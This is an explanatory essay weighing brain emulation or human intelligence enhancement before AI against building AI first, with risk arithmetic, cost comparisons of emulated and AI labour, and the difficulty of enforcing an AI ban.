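A civilization that copies or enhances its own people first can still build de novo AI afterwards, and probably will. It may therefore go through two dangerous changes, while a civilization that starts with AI goes through only one, because it doesn't face what Bostrom calls the second transition. Bostrom thinks mature AI would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving particular people, but emulations would never make AI obsolete. He calls AI "an ultimately more powerful form of machine intelligence" in a passage included in *Brain emulation*, an online index of book excerpts.

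### Why the second change might be safer

*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's reasons for expecting the second transition to be milder. Emulations could already be fast and numerous when AI arrived. They would then be closer to the AI in ability than biological people are, which would probably make it easier to control. The change would also be less abrupt because digital minds would already exist. If the civilization had copied its most gifted members, the people building the AI would also be cleverer.

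Emulation could also give the group that achieves it first more time to think. In Bostrom's example, that group is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. If they ran 100,000 times as fast as a biological brain, they could work on alignment for 50,000 subjective years before anyone else had an emulation. If they used the six months to take control of the world, they could work on it for as long as they liked.

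On computers like those of 2026, the practical limit is about five times human speed, so six months would give them about two and a half years. A detailed brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step begins. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and come back. That would leave no time for calculation, however many chips there are.

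The group could run more copies instead of faster ones, but that may be a poor substitute. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that alignment research is hard to divide among many people. AI developers can try hundreds of ideas at once and combine the ones that work. But alignment researchers often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Anyone who hasn't yet understood the reason will waste time on that class, so a thousand copies might spend much of their time repeating one another's mistakes.

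Emulations could also help to train AI. The Foresight Institute report suggests that they could oversee AI systems and provide feedback during training.

Bostrom concludes that AI would probably be less dangerous in a world that already had emulations. He is much less sure that the total risk would be lower, because creating the emulations is dangerous too. He thinks the emulation-first path should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about how biological people would manage AI.

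### Adding up the two risks

Emulation first does better only if k × s, the chance that a civilization's values survive both changes, is larger than a, the chance that they survive going straight to AI. It is easier to compare the two paths by their risks. If e = 1 − k is the risk from the emulation period, r = 1 − s the risk from the second transition and u = 1 − a the risk of going straight to AI, emulation first does better when

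r < 1 − (1 − u)/(1 − e)

If u is 1/3, Soares's guess for the share of advanced species that misaligned AI destroys, and e is 1/10, a value chosen only for illustration, then r has to be below 1 − 0.667/0.9, or about 26 percent.

| Risk in the second transition | Values survive if emulation comes first | Values survive if AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 81% | 67% |
| 20% | 72% | 67% |
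| 26% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 67% |

If emulations made AI no safer, the second transition would still carry a 1/3 risk, and the civilization's overall chance of getting through safely would fall from 67 percent to 60 percent. Emulations have to cut the risk from AI by more than a fifth just to offset the risk they add.

The result is just as sensitive to e, the risk from the emulation period. If e is 20 percent, emulation first does better only if the second transition's risk is below 17 percent. If e is 1/3, emulation first can't do better even if the second transition is perfectly safe. An e of one tenth may well be too low. The earlier illustrations for k ranged from 24 to 66 percent, which would put e between 34 and 76 percent. With any e in that range, a civilization with a two-thirds chance of aligning AI should go straight to AI.

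The comparison changes if alignment is very hard. Suppose u is 90 percent, so that nine in ten civilizations that build AI first lose their values. With k at 66 percent, emulating first is better if r is below 85 percent; with k at 24 percent, r must be below 58 percent. This fits Bostrom's view that only a pessimist should prefer emulation. However, a problem that nine in ten ordinary civilizations fail to solve would probably be too hard for many emulated ones too, so anyone who expects a high u should also expect a high r.

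### What an hour of emulated work costs

Emulations can oversee AI only if someone can afford to run them. At the Foresight Institute's workshop, Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai argued that emulation makes economic sense only if its total cost, including the scan, is no higher than the cost of AI.

At 2026 prices, emulation is far from meeting that condition. An emulation that can learn and runs at human speed would need about 20,000 AI chips, mostly for their memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $40,000 an hour, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The table compares the cost of a 2,000-word memo, which takes a person three hours to write, when produced by an emulation, a senior professional paid $200 an hour, and a leading AI model.

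| Worker | Cost of one person-hour | Cost of the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 | $600 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| AI model | – | 3 to 9 cents |

The AI figure assumes 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, at $10 to $30 per million. This assumption slightly favors the AI, because a model that reasons at length before writing might use a hundred times as many tokens. Even then, the memo would cost $3 to $9, thousands of times less than the cheaper emulation.

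The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of an AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips. A civilization with 100 million such chips could run 5,000 emulations or several million AIs. On this hardware the emulations would be neither very fast nor very numerous, which undermines one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a milder second transition.

A world where emulation came first would probably have different hardware. Most of the cost is memory for storing synapses. The $40,000 figure is based on the assumption that the model can leave out some of the weakest synapses. If it could safely leave out many more, the cost might fall to about $20,000 an hour. Chips that kept each synapse's data next to the circuit that used it, much as a brain does, might be far cheaper still. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent an hour,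 though nobody knows how to build a computer that efficient. A species with 2 billion neurons per brain could run an emulation on Earth's present chips for roughly $900 an hour.

Ordinary progress would help too. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost $200 an hour after about 15 years. In another excerpt in *Brain emulation*, James Miller imagines copying the mathematician John von Neumann and running the copy on computers that double in speed every year. After twenty years, the copy would think a million times as fast as the original. This would require communication between the chips to speed up as much as calculation.

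But cheaper computers also make AI cheaper. To catch up with AI, emulations would need hardware better suited to brain models than to AI. Even if memory were free, a brain model would probably need hundreds of times as many calculations as a program that did the same work, going by Carlsmith's estimate. Emulations could therefore become much cheaper than biological workers and still cost too much to compete with AI.

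Bostrom expects cheap machine substitutes to push human wages down to about the price of the machines, according to *Superintelligence 17*, another set of notes from the reading group. Emulations could undercut biological workers in this way and later be undercut by AI. An emulation that earned no more than an AI costs couldn't pay for its own chips. Emulations that owned land, computers or shares could live on the income, because in Bostrom's scenario capital earns everything that labour no longer does, but they would depend on the AIs to respect their property.

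A civilization might also keep a few thousand emulations at public expense as judges or inspectors, just as countries fund courts that make no profit. Its values could survive this way if the emulations had real authority over the AIs and the AIs were aligned well enough to accept it.

### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

An enhanced civilization also has to deal with AI later. Its people would be no faster than before and no easier to copy, so their main advantage would be better judgement and ideas.

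Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this advantage could be decisive. A page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical attempt. Smarter humans might manage it, and they would come "pre-aligned", since people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Another page, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, argues against handing the problem to an AI instead, because any AI clever enough to solve it would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution was safe.

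Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), arguing that developers can build AI by trial and error, because a program that fails to think does no harm, but may have only one chance to align a superintelligent AI. For alignment they therefore have to rely on theory, where greater intelligence should help most. Bostrom makes much the same argument. Enhancement could also weaken the motive for building AI, because a society with millions of geniuses already curing diseases and inventing things would have less reason to take the risk. Cleverer developers might also recognise the danger and stop.

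Benson-Tilsen also uses a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it should help. One reply, given in the second essay, is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could weaken a society's control over dangerous technology.

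That essay lists every objection Benson-Tilsen could think of, including some that Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe. Enhanced people might go into AI development, which is well paid and full of interesting puzzles. AI development can use large numbers of fairly clever people, whereas alignment may depend on a few extremely clever ones. Regulation might not speed up much, because persuading voters and negotiating treaties take patience more than difficult new ideas.

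Enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI development. Suppose that at the ordinary pace a civilization would need 60 years to solve alignment and 40 to build AI. If enhancement triples the speed of both, they take 20 and 13 years, and AI still comes first. If it quadruples the speed of alignment research but only doubles that of AI development, they take 15 and 20 years, and the solution is ready in time. Enhancement can also do harm when it speeds up both equally. A treaty that still takes 20 years to negotiate would be in force well before an AI that is 40 years away, but too late for one that is 13 years away.

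Raising average intelligence has a larger proportional effect on the number of exceptional people. If the average IQ rises by 15 points, the share of people above 115 roughly triples, from 16 to 50 percent, while the share above 160 grows 43-fold. If alignment needs people above 160 and AI development mostly needs people above 115, enhancement should give alignment some advantage. However, theoretical work on AI also needs exceptional people, and Benson-Tilsen considers it especially dangerous in the long run because it can go on without a data centre that a regulator could find.

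One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is discouraging, but almost nobody with an average IQ works on those risks either. It would be more useful to compare the share of each group that does, but the commenter doesn't.

The technical argument for enhancement seems fairly good, but the social argument is less certain. A civilization that already cooperates well would probably put its cleverer citizens to good use, but in one where firms or armies are racing to build AI, they would probably hire those citizens to build it faster.

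### How long the lead has to be

Enhancement can come before AI and still be too late to matter. According to a comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, an enhanced child needs 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, which is too long to do anything about an AI that arrives within 15. Emulations of adults could start work almost at once. The table assumes that enhanced people begin research at 25 and that emulations run at five times human speed.

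| Lead over AI | Research time for an enhanced person born at the start | Research time for an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | none | 50 years |
| 30 years | 5 years | 150 years |
| 100 years | a full career, followed by later generations | 500 years |

The new minds may also shorten their own lead by speeding up AI development. Suppose AI is 40 years away at the ordinary pace, and enhanced people join every field in year 25 and triple its speed. The last 15 years of work on AI then take five, so AI arrives in year 30. Alignment researchers also do 15 years' worth of work in those five years, the same amount they would have done without enhancement. They gain only if enhancement speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI development.

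Developing emulations before AI is also different from being ahead of rivals. In Bostrom's example, one group is six months ahead of its rivals, which gives it time to be careful. A civilization might have emulations for a century before anyone could build AI, but if a dozen competing states had them, each might hurry for fear of the others.

Nor is a longer lead always better. Bostrom distinguishes the risk of a single step, such as building AI, from risks that build up for as long as a situation lasts, such as the risk of war. Waiting can reduce the first kind but adds to the second. Suppose a civilization with emulations has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its values, and that building AI straight away would carry a 1/3 risk, which halves with every 20 years of preparation. After t years, the chance that its values survive both is

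0.99^t × (1 − ⅓ × 2^(−t/20))

This peaks at about 69 percent with a lead of 11 or 12 years. If the lead is longer than about 25 years, it falls below 67 percent, and the civilization would have done better to build AI at the start. If the yearly risk is 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the peak is 85 percent, with a lead of about 50 years. A stable civilization can therefore benefit from a longer lead than an unstable one, which has to hurry even though hurrying is dangerous.

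Selective breeding could give the longest lead over AI, perhaps starting a thousand years before the first computer. Little of that time would go into alignment, because people who had never seen a computer would hardly know what to study. The benefit would come later, when a more intelligent population began to build AI, though that population's values might also have changed over the thousand years.

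### Never building de novo AI

A civilization could also avoid the second transition by never building de novo AI. With a 10 percent risk from the emulation period and none afterwards, its values would survive 90 percent of the time. Emulation first would still beat AI first if more than 22 percent of emulation-first civilizations never built AI and the rest faced the full 1/3 risk.

Emulations would have a strong personal reason not to build AI, because it would take their jobs. An enhanced society might be rich enough not to want AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* suggests that poverty could also prevent its development. If emulations multiplied until each had barely enough to live on, nobody would have spare capital to invest in AI research. This obstacle seems unlikely to last, because poor societies can still pay for large projects. Medieval peasants had little to spare, but bishops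 and kings collected enough from them to build cathedrals.

Firms would be strongly tempted to break a ban on AI, because if an AI could do for a few dollars what an emulation did for thousands, the first firm to cheat could undersell all the others. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Inspectors on a world without emulations can look for the huge data centres that train AI, but a civilization of emulations would have such data centres everywhere, so its inspectors would have to tell whether 20,000 chips were running a person or training an AI. A world authority staffed by copies of one trusted inspector might manage this, but it would need to see inside nearly every computer, which would give it power over every emulated mind.

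A ban would also have to last indefinitely. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 50 percent chance of failing within about 700 years. Hanson expects emulations to run a thousand times as fast as humans. If the risk applied to each year of the emulations' own time, those 700 years would pass in just over eight calendar months. A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile, because it would have given alignment researchers those 700 years to work.
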